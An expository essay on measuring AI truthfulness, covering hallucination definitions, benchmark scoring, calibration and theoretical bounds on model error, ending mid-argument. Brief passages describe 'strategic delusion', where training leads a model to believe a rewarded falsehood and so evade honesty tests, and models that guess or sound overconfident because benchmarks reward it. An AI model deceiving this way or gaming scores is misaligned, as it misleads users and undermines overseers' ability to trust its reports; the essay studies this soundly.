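# Maximal truthfulness in AI: true outputs, supported claims, and why they differ

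## What "maximal truthfulness" means and the terms it needs

An AI system that answers questions in ordinary language can be truthful in the sense that most of its statements are true, or in the sense that it backs its statements with sources readers can check. Developers and researchers care about both properties, which often go together. But whether a document supports a statement is a different question from whether the statement is true of the world.

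Suppose someone asks two chatbots when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened. The first correctly answers 1932 but links to a page about the bridge that gives no opening date. The second answers 1923, the year construction began, and links to a page that wrongly gives 1923 as the opening date. Which is more truthful? The first is more useful to someone who only wants the date, but the second better helps someone who wants to know where the answer came from, and who might catch the mistake by reading the page.

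Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and Yampolskiy (2025) combined both properties with honesty in *The Right to Be Remembered*. They wrote that "maximal truthfulness" needs a layered framework that treats truth as a statistical property of a model's outputs, a relation between those outputs and outside evidence, and a norm of honest communication. Under this framework, the bridge question has no single answer. The 1932 chatbot gives the true date, but the 1923 chatbot's answer is better supported by outside evidence. One reply from each chatbot is far too little to judge how often its outputs are true or whether it is honest.

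The proposal is only a sketch. Most of the paper argues for a "right to be remembered", the claim that people's contributions should stay accessible in the digital record, and only one sentence covers the three layers. Zhavoronkov and colleagues don't formally define the layers or explain how to weigh one against another. In their discussion, truthfulness has four levels instead of three: accuracy, provenance, honesty and inclusivity. They describe accuracy in passing as the degree to which statements correspond to reality, and honesty as consistency between a model's responses and its internal representations. They also want models to signal when they have no reliable answer.

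The paper also contains a minor example of the 1932 chatbot's fault. It accurately describes MASK, a test of whether models state what they believe, but in the October 2025 version the citation leads to an article about companies donating open-source software. The layers are still worth taking seriously because researchers do measure them separately, but their exact definitions have to come from other work.

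### Replies as a probability distribution

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible reply, and these probabilities together are its output distribution. A chatbot normally draws its reply from that distribution with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

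When someone calls truth a statistical property of outputs, it is this distribution that has the property. Kalai and colleagues make the idea precise. They divide the set of plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E. For a model p̂, the error rate is

err = p̂(E) = Pr[x ∈ E], where x is a text drawn from p̂.

The error rate is the total probability that the model places on errors. If a chatbot puts 90% of its probability on replies that date the bridge to 1932 and 10% on replies with some other year, its error rate on that question is 10%, regardless of which answer it gives on a particular occasion. For hallucinations, E contains every plausible text with at least one plausible falsehood in it, so a long reply with a single wrong date counts the same as a short reply that is wrong throughout. A truth rate avoids this by measuring the share of a system's individual statements, over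 a stated set of questions, that are true.

The probabilities can depend on two kinds of material. One is what the model learned in training, which adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to fit a large body of text. Zhavoronkov and colleagues stress that this does not produce a database of separate facts. What the model learned is spread across patterns in the parameters, and it uses those patterns to reconstruct a plausible continuation of a prompt. An answer produced this way may well be true, but it comes with no document for a reader to look up.

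In retrieval, the system searches a collection or the live web for passages that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, so the distribution over replies depends on those passages as well as the parameters. If a passage dates the bridge to 1923, replies with 1923 become more probable, so a faulty page can spoil an answer that the parameters alone might have got right. Retrieval can also find only material that someone has digitised and indexed and that is still available. Zhavoronkov and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that the median web address stops working after about a decade. Readers cannot tell from a link under an answer whether the linked page shaped it. The chatbot that answered 1932 may have had the year in its parameters and added the link afterwards.

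### Two senses of "hallucination"

Researchers use "hallucination" for both faults in the bridge example, the wrong date and the missing backing. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how this came about. The term entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any part of a summary that the input document did not support, even if that part was true. Later, as models became more capable, it came to mean fluent statements that are wrong about the world, whether or not the model was given a document.

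The terms for types of hallucination have also changed meaning. In work on summarisation, an "intrinsic" hallucination contradicts the source, and an "extrinsic" one cannot be verified from it. Kalai and colleagues instead use "extrinsic" for statements that contradict the training data or external reality.

Both senses were still in use in 2026. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark for models that describe images, annotators mark whatever the image does not support. "This is a beach in Thailand" counts as a hallucination if the picture shows a generic tropical beach, presumably even if the photographer was in Thailand. "This is a street in Paris" is acceptable if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses both senses, calling conflicts with world knowledge "factuality hallucination" and departures from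 the prompt or the retrieved text "faithfulness hallucination".

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and mention a rival definition, text that has no grounding in the training data or the prompt. They argue that their lower bound on errors covers both, because they assume error-free training data and a false statement cannot be grounded in true text. The argument is fair for their purpose but fails for the 1923 chatbot, whose falsehood was grounded in a faulty page in its input. Even where the argument holds, an ungrounded statement may still happen to be true.

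Liu and colleagues think that a single definition can absorb both senses. They start from a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and, asked where he lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone testing general knowledge would mark it correct. Their remedy is to make the evaluator specify a few things in advance:

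- a reference world, which fixes what counts as true (a document, a database, the historical record);
- a view, meaning the part of that world relevant to the question;
- a conflict policy, which settles which source wins when two disagree.

Each claim in an output then comes out as true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates if at least one claim is false.

This definition works well for the 1923 answer, which is true if the linked page is the sole authority and a hallucination if the historical record overrides the page. It works less well for the 1932 answer, which is true against the record but unknown against a page with no date. Liu and colleagues hold that an evaluator should not automatically treat such unknown claims as hallucinations. Unsupported but possibly true statements, which worried the summarisation researchers, therefore do not count as hallucinations unless the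 evaluator adds a rule that whatever the page omits is false. The definition is useful because it forces an evaluator to declare what claims have to match, but a separate word for missing support is still needed.

It seems cleaner, then, to keep "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods and to say a claim has "source support" when an identified source, read in context, states or implies it. In papers, this is also called attribution, groundedness or faithfulness. A statement can be true, supported, both or neither, and the two chatbots illustrate only the cases where it is true or supported but not both.

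### Truth and truthfulness

Truth is a property of propositions or sentences, as the British philosopher Bernard Williams (2002) says in *Truth and Truthfulness*. His subject is the qualities people display in wanting to know the truth, finding it out and telling it to others. Pocius (2020), in *Truthfulness*, a dissertation on the book, makes the same distinction between truth as a property of judgments and truthfulness as a property of persons.

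Williams divides truthfulness into two basic virtues, accuracy and sincerity. Accuracy is doing the best one can to acquire true beliefs, and sincerity is saying what reveals one's beliefs. He writes of academics who have both that "they take care, and they do not lie". In AI research, "accuracy" normally means the proportion of answers that are correct. Williams uses the word to describe effort and method, so a person who is accurate in his sense can still be wrong.

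A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews shows how wrong a truthful speaker can be. Williams imagines an early human society in which people warn one another about dangers such as approaching bears. The reviewer supposes that every time someone shouts such a warning, the bear is really an enemy in a convincing bear suit. The warning is sincere, and the speaker has taken all the care that anyone could reasonably ask, so it is truthful by the standard of the two virtues, but it is also false. The reviewer counts this against Williams, since the virtues seem to keep improving justification without ever guaranteeing truth. The 1923 chatbot would be in a similar position if the faulty page were the only one available. If it could have opened a second page and did not, it has little claim to accuracy in Williams's sense.

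Sincerity is harder to carry over to machines, because it requires beliefs that a statement can match or betray. Zhavoronkov and colleagues take a model's belief to be the consistent answer it gives to neutral prompts, which at least allows for tests. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a group mostly at the University of Oxford, preferred not to rest a public standard on anything of the kind. They proposed to judge AI systems by whether their statements are true, regardless of what a system believes or why it made the statement. The paper used the phrase "maximally truthful" four years before the layered proposal, and gave it a definition. With S standing for any statement:

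- Truthful: ∀S (the system states S ⇒ S is true)
- Undeluded: ∀S (the system believes S ⇒ S is true)
- Honest: ∀S (the system states S ⇒ the system believes S)

A system that is both honest and undeluded is truthful, because it says only what it believes and believes only what is true. A system that is only honest can still believe falsehoods and pass them on. Truthfulness does not strictly imply honesty either, because a system could in principle state truths that it disbelieves, though Evans and colleagues think a fully truthful system is almost certain to be honest.

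Their case against enforcing honesty alone is partly practical. Nobody can reliably read the beliefs of an arbitrary AI system, and a developer who wanted a system free to lie could make it especially hard to interpret. A network of AI systems could also produce falsehoods without any single component contradicting its beliefs, just as a company spokesperson may sincerely repeat something that her colleagues know to be false. They also raise an objection specific to machines, which they call "strategic delusion". If training rewards both honesty and some useful falsehood, a system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the falsehood, and a test of honesty would then find nothing wrong.

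Evans and colleagues acknowledge that judging by truth also has several difficulties. A system that makes no statements satisfies the formula trivially. So does one that answers "I don't know" to everything, if that reply doesn't count as an error. They therefore want to raise both the probability that whatever the system states is true and the probability that it would state any given truth if asked. The second probability concerns coverage, the share of questions that a system answers.

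Someone also has to decide what is true, and society is often unsure. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the body that judges truth and use it for censorship or propaganda, so their working standard is more modest than the formula. It forbids "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false where an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised this. A statement more than 50% likely to be true can still fail if the system made it with far more confidence than was justified. The 1923 answer looks negligent for any system able to run another search, because the opening year of a famous bridge is easy to check. Evans and colleagues would probably excuse the answer from a system that had only the faulty page.

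The 1932 chatbot passes their test on the date, and the formula doesn't mention sources. An evaluator could object that the link is itself a false statement that the page supports the date. Evans and colleagues recognise a "broad" truthfulness that would cover more than falsehood, including true statements that mislead and a lack of openness about the limits of one's knowledge, but they set it aside as too vague for a standard and kept to the narrow kind. Even under the narrow kind, a system can be called "truthful" if it rarely states falsehoods, and it becomes more truthful as more of its statements represent the truth more accurately. Applying the standard means counting statements over a chosen set of questions.

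## Truthfulness as the share of statements that are true

If every reply either makes one statement or declines to answer, a system's truth rate is simply the share of its answers that are true. Multiplying it by coverage gives accuracy, the share of all questions that the system gets right:

accuracy = coverage × truth rate

*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) expresses truthfulness as a score on pairs of prompts and replies. A prompt c comes from a distribution of inputs d, the model draws a reply r from its output distribution p(r | c), and a measure m, which may rest on human judgement, turns a batch of pairs into a percentage. The same model can get a different percentage if the tester changes the questions, the method of sampling replies or the judge.

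The choice of questions probably matters most, because testers pick hard ones on purpose. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a suite of factuality tests from Google. For the part that tests models without web access, the researchers started with questions that many users ask, favoured less common topics, and kept only questions that five open-weight models (models anyone can download and run) had all failed. A model that scores 60% on the remaining questions would presumably do much better on everyday ones.

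The method used to generate replies can completely change the result for a single question. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test built around popular misconceptions, used greedy decoding, in which the model always continues with the most probable next piece of text. If a chatbot puts 60% of its probability on 1923 as the year the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and 40% on 1932, the correct year, greedy decoding would normally give the wrong answer every time, while random sampling would give the right one 40% of the time. Truthfulness can also depend on the earlier conversation. Ward and colleagues found that models' truthfulness stayed roughly constant over an interaction in some settings, but in others matched that of the answers already in the conversation.

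The answer key may also contain errors. Lin and colleagues wrote the reference answers and asked an outside researcher to choose between a true and a false one for 100 of the questions. The researcher disagreed with the key on 7%. Lin and colleagues suspect that some of those disagreements were the researcher's mistakes, which is plausible, but a gap of two or three points between models on such a test may mean very little.

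### The silent model

TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if and only if it asserts nothing false. "I don't know" therefore counts as truthful, and so does an irrelevant true statement. Lin and colleagues note that a model that answers "No comment" to all 817 questions would be perfectly truthful by this definition.

They therefore also scored whether answers were informative, meaning that they reduced the uncertainty raised by the question. The best model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87%. Well over half of the model's truthful answers were therefore uninformative. Other prompts changed GPT-3's truthfulness considerably but had little effect on the share of answers that were both true and informative, so a prompt can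 raise truthfulness partly by producing more evasive answers.

A model's truthfulness score depends on the rule used to calculate it. For example, suppose three models face the same ten questions. Model A answers all ten and gets seven right, model B answers six and gets five right, and model C answers none.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy | Truth rate | TruthfulQA's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
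| A | 7 | 3 | 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 5 | 1 | 4 | 50% | 83% | 90% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% | undefined | 100% |

A has the highest accuracy, B has the highest truth rate, and C scores highest under TruthfulQA's rule, which reverses the ranking by accuracy. C has no truth rate because it made no statements.

A may be at least as reliable as B on every question, despite its lower truth rate. B chose which six questions to answer, and A may have got all six right and lost its three points on questions that B skipped. A's rate would then be lower only because it attempted harder questions. To compare truth rates fairly, a tester has to look at the questions that both models answered, or at least report coverage next to the rate.

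### Larger models and popular misconceptions

TruthfulQA became well known for a different result, that larger models did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

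Lin and colleagues argued that the training objective itself rewards some falsehoods, which they call "imitative falsehoods". Larger models are better at imitating text from the web, including the superstitions and myths people write there. But the questions might instead have exploited some other weakness of large models, such as trouble with odd phrasing, because the team had tried questions out on the largest GPT-3 while writing the test and dropped those it consistently got right. Larger models did better on control questions that had the same syntax but no misconception behind them, which favours the imitation explanation.

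The finding reflects the models of its time. Most of those in the main experiments had learned only to continue text, whereas developers now also train chatbots extensively on how to answer. On more recent tests, size mostly helps, though more with some things than others. In *AA-Omniscience*, a test of specialist knowledge, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) found that larger open-weight models answered clearly more questions correctly but were not consistently better at holding back when they didn't know. Nvidia's small Nemotron Nano 9B V2 got a better overall score than some bigger models.

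Larger models hallucinated less on HalluHard, a benchmark of three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* gives average hallucination rates of 85.1% for GPT-5-nano and 71.8% for GPT-5, and of 79.5%, 65.6% and 60% for Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, in ascending order of size. The rates are high partly because the questions are difficult and partly because HalluHard also counts claims that the cited source doesn't support, so subtracting them from 100% doesn't give the share of true claims. Longer reasoning reduced hallucination overall, but models that reasoned more also wrote longer answers with more claims that could be wrong.

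### Scores in late 2026

Most current tests of factual recall descend from SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) describes its 4,326 short questions, on which GPT-4o and Claude each scored below 50% at the time. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a review and benchmark of hallucination tests, each question had to have a single answer that was supported by evidence and would not change over time. Some of the reference answers were still wrong. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) replaced the set with 1,000 corrected and filtered prompts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on them at launch, with an F1 of 55.6.

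F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy (a) and truth rate (t), 2at / (a + t), so it is high only if both are high. In the ten-question example, A scores 70 and B scores 62.5. A wrong answer lowers both accuracy and truth rate, while an abstention lowers only accuracy, so a wrong answer reduces F1 somewhat more.

Cheng and colleagues report the same quantities for the FACTS suite, under the names "accuracy", "attempted accuracy" and "hedging rate" (the share of questions not attempted). The ranking uses accuracy, so an abstention counts the same as a wrong answer. In December 2025 Gemini 3 Pro led on the closed-book questions with 76.4%. Further down the list, OpenAI's older o3 had slightly higher accuracy than its GPT-5 (57.0% against 55.7%), but GPT-5 had a higher truth rate (64.3% against 58.2%) and F1 because it declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%. GPT-5 mini declined about two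 thirds of the questions and got 16% right, yet its truth rate of 49.6% was marginally better than that of GPT-5.1, which got 43.2% right.

Web search raised most of the scores. On the separate FACTS questions that call for a search tool, Gemini 3 Pro had 83.8% accuracy and an 87.6% truth rate. Claude 4.1 Opus had a slightly higher truth rate, 88.9%, but declined more than a quarter of the questions, so it answered only 65% correctly.

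The most recent figures come from AA-Omniscience, which the testing company Artificial Analysis runs without search or other tools. Jackson and colleagues tell each model in advance that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer. With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstained, the main score is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

so a wrong answer cancels a right one and an abstention costs nothing. In November 2025 the best of 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three were above zero. A silent model would have come fourth.

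Artificial Analysis (2026) released *AA-Omniscience v1.1* in October 2026, replacing questions that had become too easy or were already public and revising ambiguous and faulty ones. Most models scored lower, which Artificial Analysis attributes to the new questions rather than to any decline in the models. The table gives four of the leading results. For Claude Opus 5.5, the other figures are calculated from its score and hallucination rate. For the other models, the share of wrong answers is accuracy minus score.

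| Model | Score | Correct | Wrong (approx.) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | 58% | 4% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48 | about 65% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | about 70% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 46 | 48% | 2% | 4% |

Gemini 4 Carbon was available only to selected users when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported its result. The hallucination rate in the last column is i / (p + i + a), the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right. Claude Opus 5.5 gave wrong answers to about one question in six. Its rate of 50% means that it gave wrong answers to half of the questions it did not get right, not that half of what it stated was false.

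Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same score, but Fable gets 20 more questions in every hundred right and 20 more wrong. Models A and B in the small example tie in the same way, since 7 − 3 and 5 − 1 are both 4. The tie depends entirely on letting one wrong answer cancel one right answer, a penalty that bears on how confident a model should be before it answers. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might halve the penalty, which would put Fable well ahead.

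The company combines the figures differently in its overall index of model ability. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives accuracy 10% of the index and non-hallucination, meaning one minus the hallucination rate, 5%. A model that never answered would have a hallucination rate of zero and so collect a third of the marks available for these two measures. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis lists MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. Such a small model can hardly know most of the answers, so it must have declined nearly everything it didn't know.

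### Validity and breadth

A model can raise its truth rate by answering less, and theorists have asked whether some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) sets the problem up as a game. There is an infinite list of candidate "languages", each an infinite set of strings. An adversary secretly picks one of them, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, eventually revealing all of them. After each string, the learner has to produce a new one that belongs to K. Since a language here is any set of valid strings, K can represent the set of true statements.

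They proved that, for any countable list of candidates, there is a method that makes only finitely many mistakes and then produces only valid new strings. This is surprising because older results show that, for many such lists, no learner can work out which candidate is K. The method works by switching to ever narrower candidates that fit the examples, so its range of outputs may shrink.

Suppose one candidate is all the whole numbers, including the negative ones, and the others are "everything from −1 upwards", "everything from −2 upwards", and so on. A learner that always names a number larger than any it has seen will never be wrong, whichever candidate is K. But it will never name most of the negative numbers, even if K contains all of them.

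Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, also required breadth, meaning that as the number of examples grows, the possible outputs must come to include every unseen string of K and nothing else. They proved that this is impossible for any list from which no learner could identify K, at least for generators whose possible outputs a program can check, which include models that predict text one piece at a time. In the number example, a learner that has seen nothing below −5 may guess "everything from −5 upwards". If K is all the whole numbers, lower numbers will keep arriving, and the learner will have to revise its guess for ever. If it instead guesses "all whole numbers" but K stops at −8, it will keep producing invalid numbers, and no later example will expose the mistake.

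The proof depends on the learner seeing only valid strings. Kalavasis and colleagues also showed that, given invalid examples labelled as such, a learner can achieve both validity and breadth for every countable list. In the number example, a single report that −9 is invalid rules out all but eight of the candidates. Developers supply something like this when they train models on people's ratings of good and bad answers, though raters don't catch every falsehood. Breadth is also an extreme demand, since it requires covering every valid string. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, found a method that stays valid in the limit and still produces a positive fraction of K, with "fraction" defined in a way that suits infinite sets.

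The theorems are correct, but they give no figure for a finite model on a finite list of questions, and they don't explain why Fable answers so much more freely than Argon. Real training text also contains falsehoods, which the basic setting excludes. In practice, coverage and truth rate have improved together. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% of the questions right and about 31% wrong in November 2025. Fable 5.1 later got 67% right and about 24% wrong. If there is a limit to how far developers can raise both at once, the models of 2025 were far from it.

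### Which errors, and how bad

Two models with the same truth rate can make their errors in different fields. When Jackson and colleagues split their results by field, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science. Grok 4 Fast ranked sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital that chose a model by the overall ranking would have missed the one that did best in health.

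Errors also differ in how much harm they can do, but a rate gives them all equal weight. In TruthfulQA, GPT-3's answers included a claim that coughing can help stop a heart attack and advice to invite in and stake a neighbour suspected of being a vampire. Each counts as one false answer out of 817, but only the first is likely to fool anybody. Lin and colleagues separately checked the categories with a real risk of deception and found that performance was still poor there. In AA-Omniscience, even a trivial mismatch gets full weight. Under its grading instructions, "1.5" is wrong where the key has version "1.5.0" of a software library, and this error counts as much as naming the wrong county in a court case.

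The hardest errors to find are those that also appear in the answer key. Lin and colleagues could write questions only about misconceptions they did not hold. Cheng and colleagues required a Wikipedia page behind every closed-book answer and had three people check each one against the wider web, which should remove most mistakes. But if Wikipedia and the wider web contain the same error, the scoring rewards models that repeat it and penalizes models that answer correctly. The checkers also treated disputed answers as inaccurate, and questions that a simple correction could not fix were dropped, so the scores mainly cover questions on which sources agree.

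One of the suite's own examples, an image question, shows how this can go wrong. The picture shows a locomotive in a Mexican museum, and the answer key gives 1949 as the year it was introduced. The model identified the engine as an EMD FT built in 1945 and dated the design to 1939. The automated judge marked this as a clear contradiction. But the manufacturer stopped making FTs in 1945, so if the model identified the type correctly, the engine cannot have been new in 1949, and the key may well be wrong.

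## Confidence that matches accuracy, and why models guess

A truth rate describes a whole set of answers, but someone reading a single answer wants to know how far to trust that one. A confidence figure can help if the system is calibrated, which means that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, and likewise at other confidence levels. Similarly, if a weather forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain.

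The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). A tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the number of answers altogether, acc_b is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf_b is their average confidence. A made-up set of 100 answers might look like this:

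| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 20 | 55% | 11 (55%) | 0 points |
| 70–80% | 30 | 75% | 18 (60%) | 15 points |
| 90–100% | 50 | 96% | 43 (86%) | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.5 × 10 = 9.5 percentage points, all from overconfidence. A low ECE can hide large errors, because opposite errors in the same bin cancel out. For example, a system might give 75% confidence to every answer on equal numbers of history and medical questions. If it gets 90% of the history questions right but only 60% of the medical ones, its overall accuracy is 75%, so the bin has no gap.

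A model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help a reader choose which answers to rely on. A second model, also right 60% of the time, accurately states 90% confidence for half of its answers and 30% for the other half. Its ECE is also zero, but a reader can rely on the answers with 90% confidence and look up the rest.

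*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures that do tell such models apart. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant model scores 0.5, no better than chance, and the second model scores about 0.81. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The constant model scores 0.24 and the second 0.15.

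### Probabilities inside the model and confidence in words

"Confidence" can refer to several quantities. For a multiple-choice question, a tester can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D from the model's output distribution. Open questions are harder because the probability of a correct answer can be split among many wordings. Testers therefore often show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. Researchers call this measure P(True). A tester can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, but that percentage is generated text and may not match the model's internal probabilities.

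DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, imagines a model with 70% internal confidence in each of 50 answers, 35 of which are right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it phrases every answer as "The answer is X", so a reader who treats each one as certain will be wrong 30% of the time. DeVilling concludes that calibration metrics measure the wrong thing. The example seems to support a narrower point, that the tester should have applied the metric to the confidence the model expressed instead of its internal confidence. If a flat assertion counts as 100% confidence, the expected calibration error for the same 50 answers is 30 percentage points.

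Later training can also make a model's internal probabilities less well calibrated. Developers first pretrain a base model to continue text, then train it further to behave as an assistant. OpenAI's histograms for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found a similar change in four families of small open models. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by an average of 9.3 points between supervised training on example answers and training on preferences between answers, while accuracy barely changed. Rescaling each model's scores with a single constant repaired most of the damage and left the two stages about equally well calibrated. DeVilling blames human raters who prefer confident-sounding answers.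 The timing of the increase is consistent with this explanation, but Moon compared existing models and did not vary the preferences to test it.

### Why a base model makes errors

Some false answers come from false training text, but Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that a base model would make errors even if its training text contained none. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) repeats the argument in a peer-reviewed version. The argument applies to programs built to match the probabilities of a whole language from a limited sample of it, which is the aim of pretraining. A program that always outputs "I don't know" would make no errors, nor would one that recites random passages from error-free text, but neither would achieve that aim.

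They first set up a yes-or-no problem in which a classifier must label each text valid or invalid. Half of the texts are valid, drawn with the probabilities they have in the training distribution p. The other half are errors, drawn uniformly at random from the set E of all plausible errors.

Any language model p̂ can serve as this classifier. It labels a text x valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. The cut-off 1/|E| is the probability that a text would have if someone picked blindly among the errors. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

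err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the model's error rate when it generates text, the total probability it places on E.
- err_iiv is the share of examples that it mislabels in the "is it valid" problem.
- |V| is the number of valid texts, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts that the model labels valid. It compares the probability that the model gives to this set with the probability that the set has in the training distribution.

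The proof counts the classifier's two kinds of mistakes. If the model labels an error valid, that text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the examples, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, so it adds more than twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The model can also label a valid text invalid because it gives the text too little probability. When δ is small, the total probability the model gives to the texts it rejects must be close to their total probability in the training distribution. The valid texts among them have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E| under the model, since each has at most 1/|E|. The rest of the total goes to errors.

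Suppose a person's birthday never appeared in a model's training data, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, one valid and 364 wrong. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model labels all of them invalid. It classifies every wrong date correctly and the valid date incorrectly, so err_iiv is ½. T is empty, so δ is 0. The bound gives err ≥ 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

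For real base models, δ should be small because pretraining pushes it down. Training lowers the average of −log p̂(x) over the training texts. Suppose we multiply the probability of every text in T by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they still sum to 1. Then δ is the steepness of this average, as a function of s, at s = 1. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the average, so training has not reached a minimum. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration. It concerns the probabilities of texts at one cut-off, and a model that gives every text the same probability would meet this condition.

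### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues estimate a base model's minimum error rate from the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It may well have memorised those facts, but their share indicates how much it has not seen. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the probability that the next item drawn is new is roughly the share of items in the sample so far that occurred only once. So if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, perhaps in obituaries, about 20% of the birthdays that come up next will belong to people the model has never read about, and it can only guess those.

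The full theorem, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the share of singletons, N is the number of training examples and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. The corrections matter more than the round figure of 20% suggests. With a hundred million examples and δ = 0, the theorem guarantees an error rate of about 18%, but with one million it guarantees less than 8%. Kalai and colleagues also show that some calibrated method makes hardly more errors than the singleton share, so for facts of this sort the bound is close to the best possible.

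These facts must be arbitrary, with no pattern that would let a model infer the ones it has not seen. The theorem gives no useful bound for facts that appear often, and models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong. It explains invented references to books and articles less well. Models have often invented them, even though real references usually appear several times, on authors' web pages and in other publications. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, but the singleton share does not predict it.

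The bound applies to base models and does not rule out a finished system that abstains. If the model in the birthday example always replies "I don't know", err is 0. The set T then contains only that reply, which has probability 1 under the model and 0 in the training text, which always gives a date. So δ is 1 and the bound is below zero. Kalai and colleagues describe an easily built system that never hallucinates. It answers from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They add that models after full training should be "poorly calibrated". They mean calibration as measured by δ, which measures how closely a model imitates its training text. A system that often abstains can still report accurate confidence figures for the answers it gives.

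### Why guessing survives later training

Many finished systems still guess when they could abstain, which needs a separate explanation. Kalai and colleagues point to the way developers score models. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used all-or-nothing grading with no credit for abstaining.

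On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets over three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so a developer who chose by accuracy would pick o4-mini. Choosing models this way probably has some effect on hallucination, but the evidence is indirect because Kalai and colleagues compared finished models and did not train any under different scoring.

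They propose to deduct points for wrong answers and to tell the model the rule in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

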